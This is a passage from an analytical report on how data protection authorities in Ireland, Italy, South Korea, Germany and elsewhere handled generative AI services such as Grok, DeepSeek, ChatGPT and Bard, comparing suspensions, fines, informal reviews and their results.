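| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January, after saying on 5 January that it had made urgent contact with X | Open, limited to illegal content since October |
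| European Commission | DSA | January | No outcome |
| DPC | GDPR | 17 February | No decision known |

The DPC was the last of the five to announce a case, and none of the five is known to have imposed a penalty over the images. X had introduced its main restrictions by mid-January, before the DPC opened its formal inquiry, so the inquiry cannot have caused them. The restrictions followed a public outcry and the first steps by several authorities at once, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

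Privacy law adds a duty to the person in the picture, whereas the DSA and the Online Safety Act mainly concern a platform's risks and the content its users encounter. Under the GDPR, making the image counts as processing even if the user never posts it. Data protection law also avoids much of the dispute over whether Grok belongs to X, because every company that decides why and how to process the photos is responsible for its own part. An EU ban on "nudifier" systems, which took effect in December 2026, addresses such tools directly, but the GDPR already applied when the images were made.

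The DPC could have gone back to the High Court in January for an urgent restriction on editing photos of real people, but it is not known to have done so. X's own restrictions may have made urgency harder to prove. However, the 2024 application had produced a result in three days, and people whose altered photos were circulating needed help faster than an inquiry could provide it.

### A second pause in November 2026

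The DPC intervened again in November 2026 over Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X had trained its models on information about people other than the agent's users, gathered through the agent. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a POLITICO report. An opt-out for Grok Bot's users would not have protected these people, who may not have known that someone they dealt with was using an agent.

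On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had promised not to train models on private communications that their agents can read. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says that such training does not comply with the GDPR. The statement doesn't name the companies, so X may or may not be among them. It also describes training that the companies had planned, whereas X had reportedly already begun such training.

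The DPC has therefore been quick to stop particular uses of data but slow to decide whether X broke the law. A company can agree to a pause without admitting anything, whereas a final decision needs evidence and legal findings that can withstand objections from other EU authorities and an appeal. But pauses alone may not deter a company much. In both 2024 and 2026, X started training first and stopped only when the DPC intervened, and it faced no published finding in between that the first round had been unlawful.

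## DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek, an AI company from Hangzhou in China, released a chatbot app that reached the top of the US App Store in January 2025. The company stored users' conversations in China. The DPC could take X to court in Dublin, but DeepSeek had no office in the EU or South Korea, so regulators had no local company to sue.

DeepSeek also had no lead authority because it had no EU establishment, so each national authority could act on its own. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists reactions in 13 EU countries, though some were only a consumer group's complaint or a request for information. Ireland's DPC sent questions on 29 January 2025 and has published nothing about them since. The EDPB expanded its ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement in general.

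Several authorities warned the public directly. Luxembourg's told people never to enter personal data in the online chatbot, and the chairman of the Dutch authority warned users that other people's data could end up in China without those people knowing. Authorities can issue such warnings quickly and without the company's cooperation, but the warnings leave users to protect themselves and others.

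### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

European authorities already had experience with a foreign company that ignored them. The American firm Clearview AI scraped billions of face photos from the internet and sold a facial recognition search tool to police forces. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million in 2024. The French authority added 5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it obeyed the original order. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it, and there is no public sign that it has paid any of the fines.

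An authority that wants to collect a fine abroad needs that country's help, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. The Dutch authority therefore said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who might be arrested if they travelled to Europe. Neither approach has produced a published result.

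DeepSeek was as hard to fine as Clearview, but it offered its service to the general public, so an authority could try to cut it off from its users instead of pursuing a fine.

### Italy's order

The Garante wrote to two DeepSeek companies on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data they collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what data they had used for training and whether they had scraped any of it. The companies had 20 days to reply, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*.

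The companies replied the next day without answering most of the questions. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores. But the website still worked, and registered users could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied. This conclusion is sound, because a company that wants to stay out of a market can block visitors from that country, as OpenAI did in 2023.

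The Garante's board ordered the companies that day to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that they had failed to cooperate, had not appointed an EU representative and had stored data in China in breach of the GDPR's security rules. Their privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. Unlike the emergency orders against Replika and ChatGPT, this one came from the full board and declared the processing unlawful from the start. The Garante also opened an investigation.

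### Why the order did not block the service

The Garante's order only told DeepSeek to stop, although the authority's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), announced that it "blocks DeepSeek". DeepSeek did not fully obey. People could no longer download the app from the Italian stores, but installed copies and the website kept working. The Garante could threaten the companies with criminal penalties and a further fine, but it would have had the same trouble enforcing these as it had with Clearview.

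Internet providers could have made the website unavailable to most people in Italy. The Garante wrote to Aiip, an association of providers that does not include the largest ones, such as TIM and Fastweb. According to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the Garante pointed out DeepSeek's violation in the letter but did not ask for a block, because no Italian law allowed it to demand one. Aiip offered to talk, but its members did not block the website. The Garante told Longo's newspaper, Il Sole 24 Ore, that it could not enforce its measures if it could not block an unlawful service. It considered working with Agcom, the communications regulator, or asking parliament for a new law.

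Italian law already allows such blocks for other reasons, including copyright infringement and illegal betting. In 2026 the European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Agcom had ordered providers to block two pornographic websites under a 2023 decree requiring such sites to check users' ages. Agcom could order these blocks even though an Italian company ran both sites and it could reach that company directly. The Garante had no power to order a block against an operator in China.

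The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj. The Garante's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), whose press summary appeared in July 2026, mentions the order but reports no result of the investigation. As of early December 2026, the Garante has announced no fine against DeepSeek.

Meanwhile, the Garante had the same problem with another foreign operator. In October 2025 it issued an urgent order against a British Virgin Islands company that runs ClothOff, a service that creates fake nude pictures from ordinary photos (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). The Garante then asked the government for the power to block deepfake platforms, according to *The Digital Kill Switch* (2026), a post by the email provider Beeble. A bill on deepfakes before the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, also describes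 the existing procedures as inadequate for such a fast-moving problem. No law giving the Garante a general power to order blocks appears to have passed by early December 2026.

Even with the power to block DeepSeek, the Garante could not have stopped everyone from using it, as the ChatGPT ban had shown. But an imperfect block can still deter most casual users, and it would have given DeepSeek a reason to negotiate.

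### South Korea's recommendations

South Korea's PIPC sent its first questions on 31 January 2025, three days after the Garante did. DeepSeek named a domestic agent on 10 February and admitted that it had partly overlooked Korean law when it launched its service worldwide. The PIPC expected the fixes to take time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app until they were done. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

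The South Korean measure restricted the service no more than DeepSeek's own withdrawal from the Italian app stores had. Koreans could still use the website and any copy of the app they had already installed, and the PIPC only urged them not to enter personal information. Unlike in Italy, DeepSeek cooperated with an inspection.

On 24 April, the PIPC published preliminary findings that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without asking users or mentioning it in its privacy policy. One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Express Tribune reported that Volcano received information about users' devices, networks and apps, as well as the prompts they typed. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services for security and to improve the user experience. The PIPC saw no need to send the prompts for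 these purposes. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending them on 10 April.

DeepSeek had also trained its models on users' prompts without offering the opt-out that its competitors did, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. The company barred children under 14 but did not check anyone's age. In its original privacy policy, it said that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written this before deciding what to collect, and that it had never gathered such data.

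The PIPC issued corrective recommendations instead of a fine. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is treated under Korean law as having received an official correction order. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report on its progress, and the PIPC planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

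DeepSeek returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April. The table combines information from Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* with details from Christakis and Raj.

| Recommendation | DeepSeek's response by 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Establish a legal basis for sending data abroad | Named four recipients, three in China and one in the United States, and said users could refuse the transfer |
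| Delete the prompts already sent to Volcano | Not verified, because the PIPC was still waiting for documents |
| Publish the privacy policy in Korean | Done, with additional terms for Korea |
| Let users refuse training on their prompts | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Find and delete data about children under 14 | Added an age check and said it did not actively collect such data; no deletion reported |
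| Appoint a domestic representative | Named an agent on 10 February |
| Improve security | Fixed the weaknesses found during the inspection |

Asia Business Daily described this as partial acceptance, whereas Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations. Both may be right, since DeepSeek could have agreed to all the recommendations before proving that it had carried them out. The missing proof concerned the people whose prompts had already gone to Volcano. A better privacy policy did not help them, and the PIPC has not publicly confirmed that Volcano deleted their data.

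### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

German authorities began a coordinated investigation in February 2025, at first to establish whether DeepSeek had an EU representative. Greece's authority eventually got DeepSeek to name one. A week after the authority's interim ruling of 21 May, DeepSeek told it that Prighter, a firm in Vienna, would be its representative. Europeans could then send their requests to Prighter, but DeepSeek still had no lead authority.

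The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BlnBDI) focused on the data stored in China. On 6 May the authority told DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal requirements for such transfers. DeepSeek refused. On 27 June, after coordinating with its counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

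It did so under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The platform must examine the report and decide whether to remove the content. The Berlin authority had no power under the DSA to order a removal.

The BlnBDI's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025) bases the complaint on Article 46 of the GDPR. A company may send personal data to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately. The Commission has made no such decision for China, so under Article 46 DeepSeek needed other safeguards that gave people equivalent protection. The Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, said DeepSeek had supplied no convincing evidence of such protection. She added that Chinese authorities have extensive access to companies'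 data and that users do not have the enforceable rights in China that they have in the EU.

By August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. The BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, confirms that both companies eventually refused. The authority planned to challenge the refusals through the stores' internal complaint systems under Article 20 of the DSA. If that failed, it could turn to an out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21, which cannot impose a binding solution. The authority has not announced the result of any complaint.

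### Whether app stores should judge privacy disputes

The BlnBDI defends its notice as a pragmatic way to deal with serious violations by using several EU digital laws together. Apple and Google run their European app stores through Irish companies, which European regulators and courts can reach much more easily than a company in Hangzhou. Removing an app from the two stores stops most new installations on phones without affecting other websites or requiring internet providers to filter traffic. The BlnBDI had already investigated the app and given DeepSeek seven weeks to respond before it issued the notice.

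The law professor Théodore Christakis objects that this makes Apple and Google "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated disputes, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* reports. An app could disappear in one EU country and remain available in another because of non-binding notices. The stores also have their own interests. Google offers a competing chatbot, so it might gain from removing DeepSeek, but it might also refuse in order to avoid setting a precedent for other apps.

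The Berlin case shows how hard such a decision can be. Christakis argues that DeepSeek's collection of data directly from German users is not a "transfer" under the GDPR. Under EDPB guidelines, a transfer requires one organisation to send data to another, and a chatbot user is not an organisation. On this view, Article 46 does not apply, but DeepSeek must still comply with the GDPR's rules on security, transparency and legal bases. The Garante avoided the problem by relying on the security rules in Article 32.

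The objection is convincing for the data that DeepSeek collects and keeps itself. But the Berlin authority also said DeepSeek passes data to Chinese processors. This can count as a transfer under the same guidelines, because DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR and sends the data to a separate company. Whether it counts as one in a given case depends on contracts and data flows that an app store cannot see.

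Christakis proposes that authorities first use the GDPR's ordinary powers. If a company has no EU base and refuses to cooperate, they could then use a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA, which the company and the store could challenge in court. This would be fairer than a notice, because a public authority would take responsibility for the legal decision. However, Article 9 only sets conditions for such orders, and the power to issue them has to come from another law. If national law does not provide that power, a data protection authority is in much the same position as the Garante was with internet providers.

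App stores are better suited to enforcing clear prohibitions. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the newly banned apps reach users. A store can often recognise such an app from its description or by trying it, but it cannot assess the protection of personal data under Chinese law that way.

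### Why the outcomes differed

Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea because the PIPC had a record of tough enforcement and the company had more to gain from the market there. The first explanation has some support, since the PIPC had ordered Alipay to destroy a model that January. But the Garante had announced its fine against OpenAI only six weeks before it wrote to DeepSeek, so the Garante's record should have worried DeepSeek too.

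The regulators' demands probably mattered more. The PIPC asked for measures that DeepSeek could take within weeks, such as a Korean privacy policy, an opt-out and an end to unnecessary transfers. It did not require the company to move its servers out of China. The Berlin authority wanted proof that German users' data were as well protected in China as in the EU, and DeepSeek cannot change the Chinese state's rights to access data. To satisfy the authority, DeepSeek would probably have had to store and process the data elsewhere or leave the German app stores.

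Italy's demands were easier to meet, but DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and the Garante banned the processing without setting conditions for lifting the ban. In 2023 the Garante had set such conditions for OpenAI after the company asked for a meeting. No similar request from DeepSeek has become public.

European pressure improved DeepSeek's privacy policy more than users' control over their data. DeepSeek added terms for the European Economic Area to the policy in February 2025, and the December 2025 version lists a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. However, Christakis and Raj found no clear way in that version for European users to opt out of having their data used for training, nine months after Korean users had received an opt-out.

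Losing European users may not have been much of a threat to DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj report that its worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model, and cite Microsoft research that puts its market share at 89% in China and 43% in Russia. They credit regulation with keeping its share low in the West, but this is hard to establish because ChatGPT and other American chatbots already had many users there, and DeepSeek's app remained available in Germany throughout.

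### Copies of the model that no order reaches

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and use to build products. The Italian order covers only what the two DeepSeek companies do with data from people in Italy, and the Berlin notice concerned only the app. Neither affects an Italian business that runs a downloaded model on its own server.

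A business that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model avoids the problem that worried the authorities most, because its users' prompts need not go to China. The business becomes the controller for those prompts, and the authorities can supervise it like any other local company. In this respect, a downloaded model is easier to regulate than DeepSeek's own chatbot.

DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it trains on personal data from public online sources, but gives little detail about the sources or how it filters the data. The Garante asked about scraping in January 2025 and has not published an answer. The BlnBDI warns in its annual report that removing someone's data from a published model could require deleting or retraining every copy.

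Governments have tried to keep DeepSeek off their own systems for security reasons, which is easier than keeping it from the public. The US Navy told its personnel not to use it on 24 January 2025, and the Pentagon began blocking it four days later, after some employees had used it for about two days. Australia, Taiwan, Japan and several European countries also restricted it on government devices.

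On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security went further and ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's own tools and any outside applications built on its technology, according to *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* (Kitson, 2026). *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls these outside applications a major tracking challenge. A supplier can adapt a downloaded model and sell the result under another name, so an agency may not know that it is using DeepSeek's technology. A data protection authority would have to look for such products in every business in the country, without an inventory of their software.

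## Ireland's review of AI products before launch

The DPC does most of its work on AI without opening a formal inquiry. Between 2021 and 2025 it discussed roughly 180 AI products and services with companies, and most of these discussions ended in recommendations, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, as well as DeepSeek, which has no Irish office.

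The Data Protection Commission calls this work a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). A regulatory sandbox normally lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. The Irish version is a voluntary exchange of documents and advice before a company starts to process personal data. A unit that specialises in multinational technology companies runs it.

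### How a review works

A review begins when a company tells the Data Protection Commission (DPC) about a planned product, or when the DPC hears of one and asks about it. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 352 exchanges with technology companies that year, on AI and other subjects. The DPC initiated 200 of them.

The company then submits its impact assessment. If it relies on legitimate interest, it also submits an assessment of the three conditions for that legal basis. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, state that companies should complete and document this second assessment before they process any data.

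The DPC can also ask to see the product. When OpenAI planned ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table, the DPC asked for a technical demonstration of the system's back end. It wanted to see the safeguards that OpenAI had described on paper.

The DPC then sends the company its recommendations. It had made 97 by June 2025, according to its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). The company can adopt the recommendations, postpone the product or launch it anyway. If it launches anyway, the DPC can recommend a pause, as it did with Meta, or go to court, as it did with X. The DPC often also asks for a follow-up report. LinkedIn's was due within five months of the start of its AI training.

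The annual report describes several reviews in enough detail to compare them.

| Product | Contact began | What the company changed | Start in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's facial recognition for finding scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures | September 2024 | Clearer notices about which photos it would process and how long it would keep the data | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | Clearer safety and privacy information, and advice to users to monitor the agent | July 2025 |
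| Etsy's customer support chatbot | March 2025 | A link to the help page in the chatbot's greeting, and storage periods in the privacy policy | September 2025 |
| LinkedIn's training on members' data | March 2025 | Less data from a shorter period, filters for sensitive pages and groups, better exclusion of under-18s, and clearer notices | Planned for early November 2025 |

Of these four companies, only LinkedIn is reported to have changed which data it would use. The other three mainly improved what they told people. Clearer notices are useful, but they are a modest result for a method that the DPC says lets it influence product design.

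### What the DPC looks at most

Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with controllers by May 2026, Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Generative AI made up 79% of that share, or about a fifth of all dealings with controllers. The DPC counted 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, a large total for an authority with 295 staff, and 498 of them were in the multinational technology sector.

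Transparency is the most common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions, which in practice are recommendations (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The DPC criticises notices that are hard to find, do not address users, or sit in features people never open. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that fraudsters would learn how to evade a detection system. The DPC holds that a company must inform people before it processes their data and cannot make up for an omission afterwards.

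The DPC also closely examines the use of legitimate interest as the legal basis for training. It says it has obtained improvements in this area, in data minimisation and in the protection of children.

### Google's delayed launch of Bard

Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, was an early test of the method. Google announced in May 2023 that Bard would launch "worldwide", but left out the EU because of privacy concerns, according to Neowin's *Google Bard's EU launch gets delayed due to privacy issues*. In June, Google told the DPC that it planned to launch Bard in the EU within days.

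Deputy Commissioner Graham Doyle responded publicly that the DPC had received no detailed briefing, impact assessment or supporting documents, as Silicon Republic reported. Google postponed the launch. Engadget's *Google forced to delay Bard AI's EU launch over privacy concerns* suggests that the DPC compelled the company, but no formal order is publicly known. Google probably did not want to risk one, since the Garante had taken ChatGPT offline in Italy less than three months earlier.

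Britain's ICO (2023) wrote to Google on 15 June to ask for its impact assessments of Bard and of PaLM 2, the language model behind it. Bard had already been available in Britain since March, whereas the DPC had made its request early enough to affect the EU launch.

Google released Bard in the EU on 13 July, about a month later than planned. Google had given users more information and changed their controls, according to a DPC statement quoted in Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Users could find out how Google used their data and opt out of some uses.

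All the reported changes concerned people who used Bard. These changes did not help people whose data Google had used to train PaLM 2, because Google had already trained the model when the DPC began its review.

### The inquiry into PaLM 2

Fourteen months later, on 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, and whether it had done so. The announcement does not mention the legal basis for the training. By then, Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models, according to GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models*.

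The DPC can ask for the assessment and check its date, but it may be harder to establish whether the law required one. That depends on how risky the training was likely to be for the people whose data was used. Google's Irish company could also argue that its American parent was responsible for the training.

As of early December 2026, almost 27 months after the inquiry opened, no decision is publicly known. The DPC did not list the inquiry among those it concluded or brought to a key stage in 2025. The Maples Group's *Legal 500 AI Guide Ireland Chapter 2026* (2026) nonetheless cites it as a sign of how active the DPC has been on AI.

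A decision would be useful even though the model is obsolete. If the DPC finds that training a large language model requires an impact assessment, developers will have to write one before they train, often months before they have a product to show. The DPC would then have grounds to ask for documents while a company could still change its training data, whereas with Bard it saw nothing until a few days before the planned launch.

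### The arguments for and against informal review

Early review suits AI training because it is very difficult to remove data from a finished model. LinkedIn's new filters cover trade union content, which can reveal union membership, a special category of data under the GDPR. A union member who complained after training could at best have kept the data out of a later model.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced companies' promises not to train on private messages. These promises also protect people who only write to an AI agent's user. Several companies made a similar promise about special category data. The DPC secured these commitments within weeks, faster than it could have completed a formal inquiry. An inquiry opened after the training could not have restored the privacy of the messages.

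The DPC also argues that its reviews give companies legal certainty. It says that after the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 its advice reflected an approach agreed across Europe. This is only partly true, because Hamburg's commissioner disagreed with the DPC over Meta's use of older posts five months after the opinion. If the DPC had proposed a formal decision, Hamburg could have lodged an objection, and the EDPB might have had to settle the dispute. The DPC consults other authorities during an informal review, but they cannot overrule its advice.

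Critics of the method point out that it depends on companies' cooperation. X began training Grok before it had finished discussions with the DPC, and the DPC's recommendations are not binding. The DPC can answer that it also has formal powers and used them against X within three months, though X had already trained on the posts by then.

The reviews are also mostly confidential. The DPC has described some of the changes that companies made, but it has not published the companies' assessments or the full text of its 97 recommendations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which recommendations the companies rejected, or whether the DPC overlooked a serious problem. Companies would be less willing to show the DPC unreleased products if competitors could read about them. This concern is much weaker after launch, when the DPC could publish its recommendations and the company's response without revealing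 trade secrets.

Courts do not review the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) advice, because a recommendation gives the company no binding decision to appeal and opponents of the training no reasoned ruling to challenge. The DPC says that it "has not approved or found compliant" the training by Meta and LinkedIn. But the Cologne court took the DPC's decision not to stop Meta into account when it allowed Meta's training, so a company can get some of the benefit of approval without receiving it.

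A regulator that advises a company may also find it awkward to punish it later. The DPC reviewed ChatGPT Agent in 2025 while it held at least part of the Italian file on ChatGPT's launch. It has separate teams for supervision and large inquiries, but the same three commissioners lead the whole authority. There is no evidence that the review has influenced the Italian case, but the suspicion is hard to dispel without a published decision.

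### Uncollected fines and a six-year inquiry

Doubts about the informal method matter more because Ireland does not have a reputation for quick and effective sanctions. Critics including noyb say that the DPC collects few of the fines it imposes, and its own figures for 2025 support them. That year it imposed about 530.8 million euros in fines and collected 125,000 euros, all from a public education body in Dublin that did not contest its fine. Since May 2018 the DPC has imposed 4.04 billion euros in total.

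The DPC replies that Irish law bars it from collecting fines until a court confirms them. TikTok has appealed against its fine of 530 million euros, which is almost all of the 2025 total. The DPC also has no financial interest in the outcome, because the money goes to the Irish state. The DPC reports a rise in lawsuits from companies, some of which sue before it has made a decision. In December 2025, for example, Meta went to court over a preliminary draft in a case about a user's access to data.

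This fairly answers the charge that the DPC neglects its fines. An authority cannot give up on a large penalty or hurry the courts, and a one-year comparison exaggerates the gap because the appeals are still pending. But a company that can delay payment for years has less reason to fear a fine, whoever causes the delay.

The DPC's own inquiries are slow too. In February 2020, it opened an inquiry into Google's use of location data after complaints from consumer organisations. More than six years later, on 21 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a fine of 403 million euros. The decision covers three location-tracking features between May 2018 and February 2020. The DPC found that Google had used location data unlawfully and unfairly in two of them and kept the data too long, and had failed to inform people properly about all three. Google has six months to comply.

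| | Bard | Location data |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | About a month | Six years and seven months |
| Result | More information and new controls for users | Findings of several violations, a fine and an order to comply |
| When people benefited | From the first day in the EU | More than six years after the period under investigation |
| Finding on whether Google broke the law | None | Yes, though Google can challenge it in court |

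People whose location Google tracked in 2018 waited until 2026 for a finding, and generative models go out of use much faster than that. If the PaLM 2 inquiry takes as long as the location case, it will end in April 2031, almost eight years after Bard's European launch. The location case was bound to take longer than a review of one chatbot, however, because it covered years of conduct in three services.

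## What the enforcement changed

Data protection authorities have often acted against generative AI services within days, but no European fine against such a service is yet beyond challenge. The table compares twelve cases. The days run from the event that prompted the authority, such as a leak, a complaint or its own first questions, to its first measure. The exceptions are Iruda and Canada, counted from the start of the investigation; Grok's training, counted from the day X began it; and Berlin, counted from the authority's demand to DeepSeek.

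| Case | Power used | Days to first measure | Suspension or delay | Main changes by the company | Money | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iruda, South Korea | Fine and corrective orders | 106 | None ordered; company withdrew the chatbot for about 21 months | New model that no longer copies users' messages | 103.3 million won imposed, no appeal known | No ruling on the sanction known |
| Replika, Italy | Emergency order, then fine | Start date unclear | 140 days | Age gate, new privacy policy | 5 million euros imposed, not final | Appeal pending |
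| ChatGPT, Italy | Emergency order, then fine | 10 | 29 days | Notices, objection forms, age checks | None kept | 15 million euro fine annulled; emergency order not tested |
| ChatGPT, Canada | Findings and recommendations | 1,128 | None | Filter before training, web search, storage limits | No fine | Not tested |
| Meta, EU | Informal request | 8 | 335 days | More notice, better objection form, more filtering | No fine | Cologne court refused to stop the training |
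| Meta, Brazil | Binding suspension | 6 | 59 days | Direct notices, shorter objection form, minors' accounts excluded | No fine known | No ruling known |
| Grok training, Ireland | High Court application | 93 | Permanent, for one dataset | Deleted the posts | No fine | Case closed by consent |
| Grok images, Ireland | Formal inquiry | No measure yet | None | Limits on image editing, before the inquiry | No fine | None |
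| DeepSeek, Italy | Ban on processing | 2 | In force since January 2025, website still open | European terms added to its privacy policy | No fine | No ruling known |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Recommendations | 15 | 72 days, new downloads only | Opt-out, Korean privacy policy, age check | No fine | Not tested |
| DeepSeek, Berlin | Notice to app stores | 52 | None; stores refused | None known | No fine | Not tested |
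| Bard, Ireland | Request for documents before launch | A few days | About a month | More information and user controls | No fine | Not tested |

### Suspensions brought changes faster than fines

OpenAI met the Garante's first seven conditions in 17 days because ChatGPT could not return to Italy until it did. The fine came 19 months after the emergency order. Comparing the two favours suspensions, however, because authorities usually impose fines at the end of a case, when the company has already changed its product.

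OpenAI could wait until after ChatGPT's return to run its information campaign and arrange age verification. The campaign was the condition that ended in a serious dispute, but OpenAI did arrange age verification. Losing access to the market was therefore a strong incentive to comply, though not the only one.

DeepSeek is the clearest exception. The Garante banned its data processing two days after sending the company its first questions, but the website stayed open. A fast order achieves little if the company can keep operating without the authority's permission.

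Fines may also influence companies that were never under investigation. In a survey reported in noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), 67.4% of data protection professionals said a decision with a fine against their own company would push its management towards compliance, and 61.5% said fines against other organisations would influence their company. These opinions do not show how companies behaved. The effect is likely to be weaker if courts annul the fines.

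The Cross-Border Data Forum article on the Rome judgment accepts that informal pressure has brought real improvements but argues that the rest of the market can learn the rules only from formal decisions. The table supports this. OpenAI, Meta and Google all changed their products, but another developer could not learn from these cases whether it may train on scraped data in Europe. Belgium's order of November 2026 gives a clearer answer, but only for users' conversations with a chatbot.

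### Notices changed more often than models

Most of the changes were to notices, opt-outs and what people saw on the screen. A company can rewrite a notice in days, whereas retraining a large model takes months and is expensive. Authorities could also ask for notices and opt-outs without proving that the model contained personal data.

Most of the exceptions are cases in which the authority acted before training. LinkedIn reduced the data it planned to use. Several companies promised the Irish DPC in December 2026 that they would not train on private communications. The Belgian Autorité de protection des données restricted future training on sensitive conversations. X deleted posts after it had trained on them, but it is not known to have changed any model. OpenAI's filter will affect the training of future models, though it is unclear whether OpenAI built it because of the Canadian investigation.

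Meta improved its notices and safeguards, but it still trained on adults' public posts, including old ones, unless they objected. Some accounts overstate how much changed, including the Cross-Border Data Forum article, which describes Meta's revised conditions as bearing "little resemblance to its original proposal".

The public often cannot judge such changes because the documents are secret. The Brazilian authority classified Meta's compliance plan and legitimate interest assessment as confidential, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy. The authority told Meta to produce public versions of the legitimate interest and impact assessments by 11 September 2024, 12 days after it lifted the suspension. Bruno Bioni, founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, welcomed the quick cooperation but said the secrecy kept people from understanding why the regulator was satisfied.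 Meta's notice to Brazilians presented the opt-out as a plain text link, with no button to draw attention to it.

### A market to lose mattered more than a local office

OpenAI, Meta and Google complied with authorities in countries where they wanted to do business. Clearview AI had no such reason to comply and ignored its fines. Companies did not need a local office to engage with regulators. Luka negotiated with the Garante without a recognised EU establishment, and DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea without an office there.

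Nor did an office guarantee caution: X has its European headquarters in Dublin, and twice it started training before the DPC intervened.

Opening a European office can even weaken the case against a company, as it did for OpenAI in Rome. *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that DeepSeek could do the same to weaken the parallel investigations by a dozen or so European authorities. DeepSeek would still have to open a genuine office and accept a permanent European supervisor, which it has so far avoided.

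### How typical these cases are

Fines are rare in European data protection cases generally. noyb calculated from EDPB statistics that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and authorities' own investigations, ended in a fine. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. An authority with a low share is not necessarily lax, because some complaints are unfounded and others end with a reprimand or an order. National authorities may also count cases differently.

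Two of the eight European cases in the table (25%) led to a fine, but the table contains the most prominent disputes. Including the roughly 180 AI products that the DPC discussed with companies between 2021 and 2025 would lower the share to about 1%.

The EDPB's annual report puts fines across the European Economic Area in 2025 at about 1.15 billion euros, though its country-by-country table adds up to 1.16 billion. That was close to the total for 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026).

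| Country, 2025 | Number of fines | Total in euros | Average in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | 530.8 million | 132.7 million |
| France | 84 | 486.9 million | 5.8 million |
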